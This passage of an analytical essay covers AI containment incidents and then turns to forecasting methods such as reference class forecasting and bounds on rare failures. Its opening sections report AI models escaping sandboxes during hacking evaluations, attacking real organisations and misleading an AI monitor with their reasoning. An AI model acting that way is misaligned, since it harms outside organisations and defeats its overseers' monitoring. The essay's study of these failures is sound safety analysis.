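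In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

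In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped its attack, but warned against reading much into three isolated cases. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this account. When it reran the research model from points within the same test, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance. Anthropic had also taken Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation as evidence of what the model believed, but stronger signs that the systems were real barely changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

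The first explanation was stated too confidently, because it rested on one favourable run and the model's account of itself. But Anthropic ran the experiments that could disprove it and published the results within about six weeks. OpenAI had left warning signs unresolved for about as long.

Anthropic's failure is hard to blame on a general lack of concern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. But in the security drive Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

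OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, because it mostly covered its own staff's use of coding agents. Both companies watched their models less closely in the hacking tests, where they had removed the other safeguards. If a sandbox fails in one series of tests out of 100 and monitoring misses one escape in ten, an escape will go unnoticed in one series out of 1,000, provided the two failures are independent. Without monitoring, that rises to one in 100, and the sandbox would have to fail a tenth as often to give the same protection.

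Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal this behaviour either. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a wider criticism from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how those companies actually use the models.

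Sometimes a safeguard isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Testing how well the filters recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed the problem.

After the July incidents, Anthropic added software that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. It now asks outside firms to check that a sandbox is sealed and that each task has a solution. It also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate and access to records from outside the incident dates.

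### How often does containment fail?

Taking the outside view requires a base rate, which depends heavily on what the planner counts. Anthropic's first search found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. It then came across a seventh while gathering records for METR. Seven runs in the roughly 481 million transcripts it later searched is about one in 69 million. That rate is almost 3,000 times lower, although the models had behaved no better. The larger search included vast numbers of records unrelated to hacking, so its rate is a very poor guide to the next hacking test.

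Counting failures per year makes more sense. Anthropic ran cybersecurity evaluations from February 2025 until it halted them in July 2026, about 17 months later. Four incidents in that time is a rate of 2.8 a year. If incidents happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻²·⁸, or about 94 per cent. But a single firm built the tests in all four incidents, and each involved a sandbox that was wrongly open to the internet. If the four count as one failure, the rate is 0.7 a year and the chance is about 50 per cent.

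A developer that runs such tests with safeguards off should therefore start by assuming that an escape within a year is at least as likely as not. Better sandboxes should reduce the risk, while more capable models may raise it. A year without an escape would be good evidence of improvement if the old rate was 2.8 escapes a year, because only 6 per cent of years would have been free of escapes at that rate. It would be weak evidence if the old rate was 0.7, because about half of years would have been free of escapes anyway.

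This estimate may be too high for other developers, since Anthropic is in the sample only because it found failures. It may also be too low, because the count is probably incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. The larger search found no others of similar severity, but it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts selected in the first stage, and an AI reviewer could be misled by a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that one type of AI monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the systems were simulated.

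US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply did not address his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised sandboxes in the past year. Anthropic's figures for attacks on outside organisations do not answer it either, because a model can leave its sandbox without attacking anyone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across major developers. That total includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so it is not a count of escapes. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, which would give planners a better base rate.

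### Did the companies change their minds?

Pausing training loses a company money and time, so a pause is better evidence of a change of mind than a promise to do better. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic then disclosed that it had halted some training of unreleased models for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause (Nolan, 2026). Both companies evidently thought their existing controls were not good enough for training to continue as before.

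OpenAI may also have been responding to pressure from politicians and the public. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called OpenAI's pause sensible "whatever its motivation". On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack. The model was never meant for release, so OpenAI gave up fairly little by stopping it. OpenAI also delayed its most advanced training runs, which was probably a bigger sacrifice and is better evidence that it had lost confidence in its controls.

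In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The report with the new rating covered the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic found its own incidents, so those incidents may not explain the change.

About a month after publishing its technical report, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, as Gioino reports. OpenAI was still building some of its planned new controls when it published the technical report, so the escape does not show that the full plan would fail.

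### A broken safety culture?

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on twelve major launches, resigned and criticised the company in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He argued that AI developers need layers of redundancy and careful planning, as nuclear power stations and busy airports do. In extracts published by the blog thezvi, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

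Robinson thinks OpenAI fixes problems only once they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him calling for "humility that isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". This suggests a selection effect. If today's leaders reached the top through bold bets, they will tend to be bolder than most people, even if many equally bold people failed.

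Joshua Achiam, one of the OpenAI employees who replied in a personal capacity, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", but said that practices which had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough. Robinson also calls the need for stronger practices new, so the two disagree less than the headlines suggest. If they are right, OpenAI's main mistake was expecting the dangerous capability to arrive later than it did, a timing error like those in the previous section. The blog thezvi disagrees, arguing that the company should have prepared before the need arose.

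Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended the company's practice of releasing models in stages and learning from their use. He argued that if this has become too dangerous, the company will have learned that through the practice itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets having promoted the idea. He says that releasing a model with flaws the company already knows about gets models out sooner but doesn't help the company learn faster.

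Brundage's argument was about products, but it also applies to the July tests. When OpenAI resumed them on 7 July, it already knew that agents could take over one of its services. It did learn more from what happened next, but Hugging Face was harmed in the process.

Hiring experts from older industries would probably help, but would not be enough. NASA and Boeing employed many such people and still put too much trust in weak evidence.

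### Overconfident, or merely wrong?

Some safeguards will fail even if every estimate of the risk was right, so a failure does not prove that anyone was overconfident. Critics who know only that a safeguard failed often call its designers overconfident when they mean the designers were wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic showed their confidence mainly through decisions, so it is fairer to ask what level of risk would have justified each decision. On 27 June OpenAI could have stopped the test for a day to investigate. It later lost two weeks of some training because of the attack. On those figures alone, a day's delay was worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 14 chance (about 7 per cent) of preventing the attack. The true threshold was probably lower, because a day of training is likely to be worth more than a day of one test, and this calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

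The on-call staff knew that agents were communicating without permission and using the package service to move through the network. Another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier. Anyone who knew both facts should have put the risk above 7 per cent, but possibly nobody knew both. OpenAI as a company therefore looks overconfident, but it is less clear that the people who made the decision were.

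Anthropic's mistake is easier to judge, because checking whether a sandbox can reach the internet takes very little effort. Anthropic or Irregular should have checked before every test, even if both thought a mistake was unlikely.

### The case for and against bias

Cognitive bias would explain why so many of these errors were optimistic. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert and resumed testing after a partial repair. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the company's first account of its incidents was too favourable. A plausible psychological mechanism is that people who can explain each setback by its own special cause may not notice the pattern. A faulty service and an impossible task each have an obvious repair, and neither seems like a reason to stop everything.

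The published record is biased towards missed warnings, because developers rarely write technical reports about harmless alerts that staff took too seriously. If a monitoring tool raises 500 harmless alerts for every serious one, someone who dismisses them all is right 99.8 per cent of the time. To show that staff were biased, researchers would need to know how many alerts the staff received, which ones they investigated and what they found. Anthropic did sometimes act early. In February 2026, for example, it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was gaming its rewards.

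Haste could have caused the same errors even if no one was optimistic. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them. A manager may know the checks are inadequate and go ahead anyway because a rival is close behind. If she already accepts the record of past failures, showing it to her is unlikely to change her decision much.

Bias is also a less convincing explanation if people with no stake in the project were just as surprised. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her reaction suggests that the scale of the attack was hard to foresee, though not that OpenAI's staff were right to dismiss the earlier warnings. Researchers could test this by giving outside security engineers only the information available on 27 June, mixed with ordinary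 alerts, and asking which tests they would stop. If they stopped this one and OpenAI's staff did not, bias or pressure inside the company would be a more likely explanation.

### Did the companies conceal anything?

The clearest sign of concealment would be a private estimate that contradicted the same person's public assurance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the incidents contain no such estimate, but companies have little reason to publish evidence against themselves. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had warned it of the risk beforehand, and says the company did not fully answer.

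OpenAI was forthcoming in some ways but limited what outsiders could examine. It announced its role a day after making the connection with Hugging Face, and later volunteered that a team had noticed the agents' activity in late May. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period they examined formally began on 26 June, though virtually all their data came from 7 July or later. On either account, the investigators could not examine the warning that OpenAI had missed in May.

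Jackson and Ford object that a company with a financial interest in the result chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They accept that the company may have had legitimate reasons, such as the size of the task and the shortage of time. But a narrow scope protects a company from unwelcome findings even if the company didn't choose it for that purpose.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Without the earlier drafts, readers cannot tell whether those changes corrected mistakes or softened criticism.

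Anthropic's reversal in September is evidence against it having meant to mislead people in July, because its own work undermined its milder account. For OpenAI, the most useful evidence would be the messages its staff exchanged in late May and on 27 June. These could show whether the people who let the test continue thought the agents were harmless, had never heard what the first team saw, or understood the danger but did not want to lose time.

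## Does comparison with past projects correct a forecast?

People who know that similar projects overran often leave that knowledge out of their forecasts. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a fixed procedure for including it, and the British government has required a version for large transport projects since the early 2000s.

### Five steps and a formula

Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps, shown here for the reactor shutdown system that a team expects to finish in 14 months.

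1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known. The company has built twenty earlier shutdown systems.
2. Find out how the outcomes varied. The systems took 20 months on average, and about nine in ten took between 14 and 26.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the new project. The team's estimate is 14 months.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. The measure is the correlation, r, which is 0 if the estimates are useless and 1 if they follow the outcomes perfectly.
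5. Move the estimate towards the class average, keeping only the share r of the distance between them.

The formula for the last step is:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

If r is 0.3, the team's forecast becomes 20 + 0.3 × (14 − 20), or 18.2 months. If r is 0.8, it becomes 15.2 months.

A company that has kept no record of its estimates can ask the team how often it could correctly predict which of two projects would finish first. If the team says it would be right for a share p of pairs, 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for r. A share of 65 per cent gives 0.3, and 90 per cent gives 0.8. Kahneman and Tversky warn that hindsight makes people overrate how predictable outcomes are, so the team's answer will probably be too high and the correction too small.

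The class also supplies a range. Kahneman and Tversky multiply the width of the class's range by √(1 − r²), so the 12-month range for shutdown systems shrinks to 7.2 months if r is 0.8. If r is 0.3, it shrinks only to 11.4 months, because a weak estimate adds very little information to the record.

The formula corrects forecasts that are too extreme, but it leaves much of the error if everyone's forecasts are too early. In Buehler's study, students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.77. For a student who forecast 33.9 days, the formula gives 38.9, which is still more than two weeks below the average actual time.

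The company could catch this with a check that Kahneman and Tversky suggest for another purpose. It would ask the team how many of the twenty earlier systems looked more promising at the same stage. A forecast of 14 months implies that only about one did. If the team answers ten, its project is average, and its uncorrected estimate should have been 20 months.

### Reading an uplift off the record

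Kahneman and Tversky noticed that projects too different to compare in months or pounds can often be compared by their percentage overruns. Flyvbjerg built a method called reference class forecasting on this idea. The forecaster collects the percentage overruns of similar past projects, decides what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and adds a percentage called the uplift to the new estimate. If a 20% chance is acceptable, the uplift is the overrun that only 20% of the past projects exceeded.

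Suppose an AI developer plans six months of safety testing. Half of its past tests overran by more than 40 per cent, and one in five overran by more than 90 per cent. The developer should plan for 8.4 months (6 × 1.4) if it accepts an even chance of finishing late, or 11.4 months (6 × 1.9) if it accepts only a one-in-five chance.

Applying an uplift is close to using the earlier formula with r set to zero. Every official plan in effect forecasts an overrun of zero, so that forecast doesn't distinguish between projects and should get no weight against the record. Unlike the formula, an uplift removes an error that all the forecasts share. It also keeps the full differences between estimates, so an unusually low estimate stays unusually low.

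In 2004 Flyvbjerg, in *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, provided uplifts for Britain's Department for Transport. These are some of them:

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrun | Uplift for a 20% chance of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Railways, metros and trams | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

Flyvbjerg recommends the lower uplift for funders with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But a few very large overruns usually outweigh the savings, so these funders need to use the average overrun instead of the median. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project*, prepared for Edinburgh's council, drew on 89 extensions to tram and light-rail lines. Their median overrun was 17 per cent, but the average was 32 per cent. A funder with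 a hundred such projects, each estimated at £1 million, would set aside £117 million using the median but should expect to spend £132 million.

### Edinburgh's trams

According to Flyvbjerg, the first recorded use of the uplifts was on Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the line's business case for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated £255 million and added £64 million for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the £255 million and calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million an 80 per cent chance. Arup thought these figures were probably still too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at final approval and the tram was at a much earlier stage.

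Edinburgh later dropped one of its two planned lines and shortened the other, so the final cost is not a direct test of Arup's figures. The line it built, from the airport to York Place, cost about £776 million. The Independent's *Edinburgh tram scheme had ‘litany of avoidable failures’, inquiry finds* (2023) reports that a public inquiry put the full cost at £835.7 million, including borrowing costs, compensation and outstanding claims.

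The promoter's business case of December 2007 put the cost at £498 million, including just under £49 million for risk, which was supposed to be enough with 90 per cent confidence. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* explains that staff listed the risks, judged the likelihood and cost of each, and combined them in a computer simulation. This avoids dismissing many small risks one at a time, but the result is only as good as those judgments. When a colleague suggested another £25 million in case the designs changed, one manager responded with "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE". Staff allowed about £11.5 million for the risks of moving pipes and cables, and that work overran by about £50 million.

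Without its risk allowance, the 2007 estimate was about £449 million. The rail uplift for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget would have raised the estimate to £705 million, and Flyvbjerg's 68 per cent uplift, for a 90 per cent chance, would have raised it to £754 million. The line eventually cost more than either figure, even though it was shorter than planned, but the comparison is rough because the uplifts exclude inflation. The council would have been much better warned by past rail projects than it was by the simulation, but its budget would still have been too small.

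Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the main cause of the trouble was the construction contract, whose terms led to disputes that stopped the work. A larger budget would not have removed that cause. The inquiry recommended that future business cases take account of optimism bias. It also recommended that promoters wait for designs and pipe diversions to be complete before awarding the construction contract if their business case assumes this, or else write a new business case.

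### Have the rules made British forecasts better?

The Green Book is the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. Since 2003 the Treasury has told officials to adjust estimates of cost, time and benefits for optimism, using data from past projects. The 2018 edition says the data should ideally come from the organisation's own record, and the adjustment is not the same as a contingency fund. According to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the 2022 edition suggests that managing risks well can justify a smaller adjustment.

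That concession is reasonable, but it reintroduces the inside view. Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody has established how large a reduction a given amount of risk management justifies. Even according to the 2004 guidance, placing a project within its class involves some intuition and is therefore open to optimism bias. For the Newhaven extension, Oxford Global Project listed precautions such as soil surveys and advanced designs, and concluded that the project might be less risky than others in its class, but could not quantify the difference.

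Funders also have to decide how much risk to accept. According to Oxford Global Project, the funding for the high-speed railway HS2 left a 33 per cent chance of an overrun. At those odds, its overrun is weak evidence against the method. The size of the overrun matters more, because a cost far beyond the worst cases in the reference class would suggest that the forecasters had chosen the wrong class.

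*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects, all approved after the 2003 rules, with an earlier study of 50 large public projects. The average overrun fell from 38 per cent to 5 per cent. Sixty-two per cent of the later projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50 per cent. In the United States, where planners had not used the method, 53 per cent of 68 projects stayed within budget, against a target of 70 per cent.

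The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. Of the 39 British projects, 35 were roads, and Flyvbjerg found that roads overran by only 20 per cent on average even without uplifts. The 62 per cent of projects that stayed within budget could also be luck. If each project had an even chance of staying within budget, at least 24 of the 39 would do so about 10 per cent of the time.

An uplift can also reduce overruns without lowering costs. A project with a budget of £100 million and a final cost of £138 million overruns by 38 per cent. If the funder raises the budget to £131 million and the cost stays the same, the overrun falls to 5 per cent. The method is meant to work this way, but it means Park's result doesn't show that anyone planned or managed projects better.

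Individual forecasts remained poor even though the average improved, as with Buehler's students who applied their own record. The British projects ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over, and their overruns had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American ones. This wider spread is evidence against Park's conclusion that the method makes forecasts more stable.

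Park measured only completed projects, and only the cost increases that came after the design was finished. Eliasson's Swedish data suggest that most cost growth comes before that.

Other evidence is mixed. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found that most comparisons favoured the method. In Turkey, for example, it improved forecasts for public buildings. But a study in Iceland found no urgent need for it because road forecasts there were already fairly accurate. A long study of one large Danish project found no improvement. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have prevented some bad investments but also ruled out some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

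### Choosing the class

The choice of reference class can change a forecast more than any later calculation. Oxford Global Project started with 152 light-rail projects and tested whether region, length, age or type affected overruns. Only type did, so it dropped the new lines and kept the 89 extensions and upgrades. The Newhaven extension had a basic estimate of £164 million. The forecast with an even chance of overrun was £192 million using this class, but would have been £230 million using Flyvbjerg's broader rail class. For a one-in-five chance of overrun, both classes gave the same uplift of 57 per cent.

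The statistical case for dropping the new lines was much stronger for delays than for costs. The difference in cost overruns had a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear by chance one time in twenty if there were no real difference. Four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 19 per cent of the time. Even so, it makes sense that extending a line is easier than starting one.

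A team could try several defensible reference classes and report the one with the lowest uplift. A board could prevent this by having someone outside the project choose the class before seeing the overruns, or by asking for the results from every plausible class.

A narrower reference class contains more similar projects, but fewer of them. The 2004 guidance suggests a minimum of about ten. With only ten, there is an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that all of them had smaller overruns than the true 80th percentile. In that case, the uplift meant to leave a one-in-five chance of overrun would be too low.

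Comparable past projects are harder to find for new technology. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. This is better than having no reference class, but forecasters may disagree widely about which projects are similar. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss outcomes worse than any in the record.

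### What people do once they expect an uplift

Flyvbjerg also accepts that managers may spend a reserve because it is there. Suppose a road would have cost £110 million, but an uplift raises its budget from £100 million to £132 million. If the managers spend the full £132 million, the forecast will look accurate, but the public will have paid £22 million more than necessary. The funder can reduce this risk by giving the managers a lower budget and controlling the rest itself.

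Promoters can offset the correction by lowering their estimates. If a promoter knows that officials will add 57 per cent and wants a final figure of £100 million, it can submit an estimate of £64 million. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this. The average overrun of 5 per cent that Park found suggests that British promoters have not cancelled out the whole correction, at least on roads.

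A uniform uplift also does not correct for a promoter who understates costs more than others do. Suppose one city honestly estimates £100 million for a tram line, and another submits £80 million for a line that will cost £115 million. A 40 per cent uplift raises the figures to £140 million and £112 million, so the misleading bid still looks cheaper. The uplift may show that neither line is worth building, but if the government can fund only one, it will choose the wrong one on cost.

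Uplifts that differ between classes of project can change which project has the lower estimate. A road estimated at £100 million becomes £115 million with a 15 per cent uplift, while a railway estimated at £90 million becomes £126 million with a 40 per cent uplift. This helps a government choose between a road and a railway, but not between two railways, because both get the same uplift.

### Classes for an AI developer's safety schedule

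An AI developer has no large public record of safety projects to consult, but it could use several imperfect classes.

| Class | Why it might fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety projects | Same managers, staff and pressures | Few cases |
| Software projects | Many cases and similar work | Overruns vary enormously |
| First-of-a-kind engineering | Similar novelty | Different work and pace |
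| Attempts to solve open research problems | Similar uncertainty about whether a solution exists | Many never finish |

The developer's own record is probably the best guide for repeated work, such as testing each new model before release. If the developer measures overruns in percentages, it can combine projects of different lengths. For unfamiliar engineering, it could compare the results from its own record with those from software and first-of-a-kind projects. Software projects alone give little guidance, because Flyvbjerg's uplifts for IT systems range from 10 to 200 per cent.

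Research is harder to forecast because some projects never succeed, and an overrun can be measured only for those that finish. If three in ten comparable efforts never succeeded, no uplift to the schedule can give an 80 per cent chance of success. A reference class that leaves out abandoned projects conceals the risk of failure, as Seymour Fox's comparison would have done if he had recalled only the teams that finished. A plan to solve an open safety problem within four years therefore needs an estimate of the chance that it fails altogether, as well as a later completion date.

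Even a rough uplift can change a decision. The developer in the earlier example planned to finish its safeguards in month 18, six months before it expected the dangerous capability. If its safety work usually overran by 40 per cent, the safeguards would be ready in about month 25, a month after the capability was expected. The developer would then have to start earlier, assign more people or delay the model, because changing the date in the plan would not by itself reduce the risk.

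Forecasts of when a capability will arrive need their own reference class, because they can be too early or too late. If AI tools have made safety work faster, forecasts based on old records may also overestimate how long it will take, although METR's trials suggest that a developer should measure the speed-up before relying on it. To build a useful class, the developer would need to record each safety project's original and actual finish dates, and include the projects it abandoned.

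## How can the estimate of a rare failure be corrected?

A project manager can calculate an uplift from past overruns because nearly every finished project has a completion date and a final cost. There is much less data on rare failures. The chemical company's earlier shutdown systems failed three times in about 3,000 demands, which gives the company a rough base rate. A new type of system may have no recorded failures because it is safe, or because hardly anyone has used it yet.

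### What failure-free testing can show

If a system fails on a share p of demands, its chance of handling n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. At that confidence level, 300 failure-free tests support a rate below 1 in 100, and 3,000 support a rate below 1 in 1,000. For 99 per cent confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). These figures assume that the tests match real use and that the testers notice every failure.

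Regulators expect some airliner systems to cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running one machine. The target is not excessive, because even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*).

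Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should see only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free, and a one-in-eleven chance that the next 10,000 will be. To see a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, they would need to have already observed a billion.

Testing many copies of the software at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that testing against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

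Repairing faults as they appear is not enough to reach such targets either. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early and are left with the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a new period of failure-free testing after each repair.

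Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Testing cannot rule out a small dependence between versions. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing has only about an 8 per cent chance of revealing it.

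The reactor shutdown system is easier to test because it seldom has to act. If a simulator can run one demand a minute, 30,000 demands take three weeks, and a run without failures would support the team's claim of one failure in 10,000. Computers have made such testing much cheaper since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their article, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the remaining doubt increasingly concerns whether the simulator and the program that checks its answers are right. They also said they had not set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

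Sometimes the sensible correction is to claim less reliability. In the early 1990s, the shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the weaker claim and licensed the plant, and statistical tests later supported the claim.

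### Doubt about the argument

When testing cannot reach the target, engineers have to rely on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on condition that the calculation is sound. The overall risk is:

P(failure) = P(failure if sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if unsound) × P(unsound)

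Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, a thousand times the reported risk. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would lower the reader's total by only about 0.1 per cent.

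The problem is worst for the smallest estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the danger of a black hole at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Accepting that as the overall risk would require believing that the chance of a dangerous mistake in the physics was just as small. Nobody's record of being right could justify that belief, but this does not mean the collider was dangerous.

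Error rates in other expert work make it look unreasonable to put the chance that a safety argument is seriously flawed at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals contained errors. None of these figures is a base rate for safety arguments. Many of the errors were harmless and flawed papers often escape retraction, so the figures may overstate or understate how common serious flaws are.

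Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the doubt by judging the theory, the model and the calculation separately. If an engineer is 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 99 per cent sure that the model fits the system and 99.9 per cent sure of the arithmetic, the argument has about a 98.8 per cent chance of being sound. Most of the doubt comes from the model, so she should spend her time checking it. Boeing's battery estimate was wrong because its model assumed that a short circuit would stay in one cell.

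Doubt about an analysis should raise a very low estimate of risk, even though a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues explain that an estimate very close to zero has almost no room to fall. Doubt should lower an estimate close to certainty, so General Electric should have been less confident in its forecast that a moon landing would almost certainly fail.

The probability of failure if the argument is unsound is much harder to estimate. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the overall risk in the example could be anywhere from about one in a billion to one in 1,000, depending on this guess. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore use the same formula and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

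A fallback claim, which limits the accident rate if the main claim is wrong, can narrow that range. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that an accident will happen less than once in a billion demands, and certain that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The assessor can then put the risk at no more than about one in 100,000 per demand. Lowering the rate in the main claim would barely change this bound, but lowering the fallback rate to one in 100,000 would reduce it to about one in ten million.

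Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that safety analyses often contain the material for such a fallback, though that material would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. The shutdown team could base its fallback on the failure rate of the company's earlier systems. If the board is 90 per cent sure of the team's estimate of one failure in 10,000 demands, and otherwise expects the old rate of one in 1,000, it should plan for about one in 5,300. This figure is too optimistic if the new design could be less reliable than the old ones, as new rockets often are on their first launches.

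### A bound for the most cautious assessor

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. A claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 is therefore incomplete until someone states their confidence in it. Engineers sometimes avoid doing so by gathering evidence for a strong claim, then stating a weaker one and treating it as certain. Some of the reasoning about Sizewell B seems to have followed this pattern, with experts who were reasonably confident of one in 10,000 claiming only one in 1,000 as a precaution.

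Bishop and colleagues worked out in 2011 when this is justified. Suppose an assessor believes that the failure rate is no higher than p, but gives this claim a probability x of being false. In the worst case, the system fails at rate p if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then p(1 − x) + x, which equals p + x − px.

An assessor with an argument for a failure probability of one in 10,000 can claim one in 1,000 only if their doubt about the argument is below about 0.09 per cent. A doubt of 1 per cent limits the claim to about one in 100, even if the argument was for one in a billion. Bishop and colleagues call this bound too conservative to be useful by itself, because it assumes that a flawed safety argument means certain failure, which few people think.

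The bound improves quickly once the system starts working. For an original claim of one failure in 2,000 demands, their figures give these worst cases:

| Demands without a failure | Assessor 90% confident in the claim | Assessor 99% confident in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 236 | 1 in 1,170 |
| 50 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,860 | 1 in 1,980 |

Fifty demands without a failure would, on their own, support only a failure rate below about 6 per cent. They support a much lower rate here because the assessor was already confident that the system was good, and the fifty demands make it very unlikely that the system is terrible. In this version the bound can never fall below the original claim. To get a lower bound, the assessor must specify more at the start, such as their confidence in a stricter claim or a probability that the system has no faults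 at all.

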